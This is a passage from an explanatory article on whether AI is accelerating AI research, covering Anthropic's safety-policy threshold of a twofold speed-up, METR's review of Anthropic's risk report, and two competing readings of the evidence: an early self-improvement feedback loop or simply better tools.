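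The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters mainly because of how Anthropic applies its safety policy. The policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, and the company uses a factor of 2 to judge whether this has happened. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

A private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and argued that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

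In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and concluded from the assessment and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

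On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Either an observed or an expected speed-up is enough under the policy, so the announcement doesn't mean that Anthropic had measured a doubling caused by AI.

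METR's central figures are consistent with that distinction. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR's range is wide enough that the true figure could easily be above or below 2. Unless a company commits in advance to one way of measuring, it can choose the analysis that puts it on the side of the threshold it prefers, which limits the threshold's use as an alarm. Including expected progress helps, because safety measures take time to prepare.

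### A feedback loop or better tools

People who accept all these figures can still disagree about what they mean. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop for AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters on the automation of AI research. Toner and colleagues describe two interpretations raised there.

On one reading, companies are in the early stages of the feedback loop that Good described. AI does a growing share of the development work, each new model can do tasks that the last one couldn't, and eventually no step needs a person. If no lasting bottleneck appears, progress keeps getting faster.

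On the other reading, AI is an ordinary extension of the tools researchers have always used. Programmers once wrote machine code, the raw instructions a processor carries out. Modern programming languages made programmers far more productive without replacing them. On this view, progress would be slower and level off much earlier, because the steps that tools can't do would eventually take up most of the time.

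At the time, the workshop's participants had mainly anecdotes. In one, an employee of an AI company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than a person could make alone. The 2026 data is much better, but it is consistent with both sides' views.

| Finding at Anthropic | As an early feedback loop | As better tools |
|---|---|---|
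| Claude writes over 80 percent of merged code | AI has taken over one major task and will take over others | Typing code was the easiest part to automate |
| Human review has become a bottleneck | AI reviewers will remove it | People limit the pace, as Amdahl's law predicts |
| Models improve about twice as fast | The loop has started to speed up | A better tool has brought a single gain |
| AI works mainly as an assistant | Full autonomy is the next stage | Judgement is a different kind of work |

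Toner and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, warning that new data may not settle the dispute because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Their disagreement depends largely on whether progress comes mainly from rare insights or from a great deal of routine effort. Anthropic argues that it comes mainly from routine effort. It says ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, AI could speed up most of the work even if it never learns to choose good problems. Anthropic also acknowledges that progress may stall, for example because more data and computing power can't produce good judgement, but considers this unlikely.

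*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into stages, which makes the dispute easier to test. Better models have to provide more research labour. That labour has to increase the total research effort, even if computing power for experiments stays the same. The extra effort has to produce better models. Weakness at any stage can keep the loop from speeding up by itself.

METR's findings made Davidson much more confident about the first stage, since a moderate improvement in models seems to have brought a large increase in labour. They had only a slight effect on Davidson's view of the second stage. A doubling of the pace rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power would hold research back, but a shortage could still appear later, when thousands of agents compete to run experiments on the same chips. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12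 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

Davidson therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but still considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. Full automation would not guarantee an explosion, because an AI system could do every step of AI research without people and still improve more and more slowly, as in the invented example where each round adds half as much as the last.

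The readings predict different results on METR's main measure. If a feedback loop is under way, the speed-up should keep growing with each generation of models, even when computing power grows no faster than before. If AI is a better tool, the speed-up should settle at some level, perhaps not far above 2. The November estimate had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so one more like it might not be enough to distinguish between the readings. Researchers would need a series of estimates based on the same tasks, with harder tasks added before the models reach the top scores.
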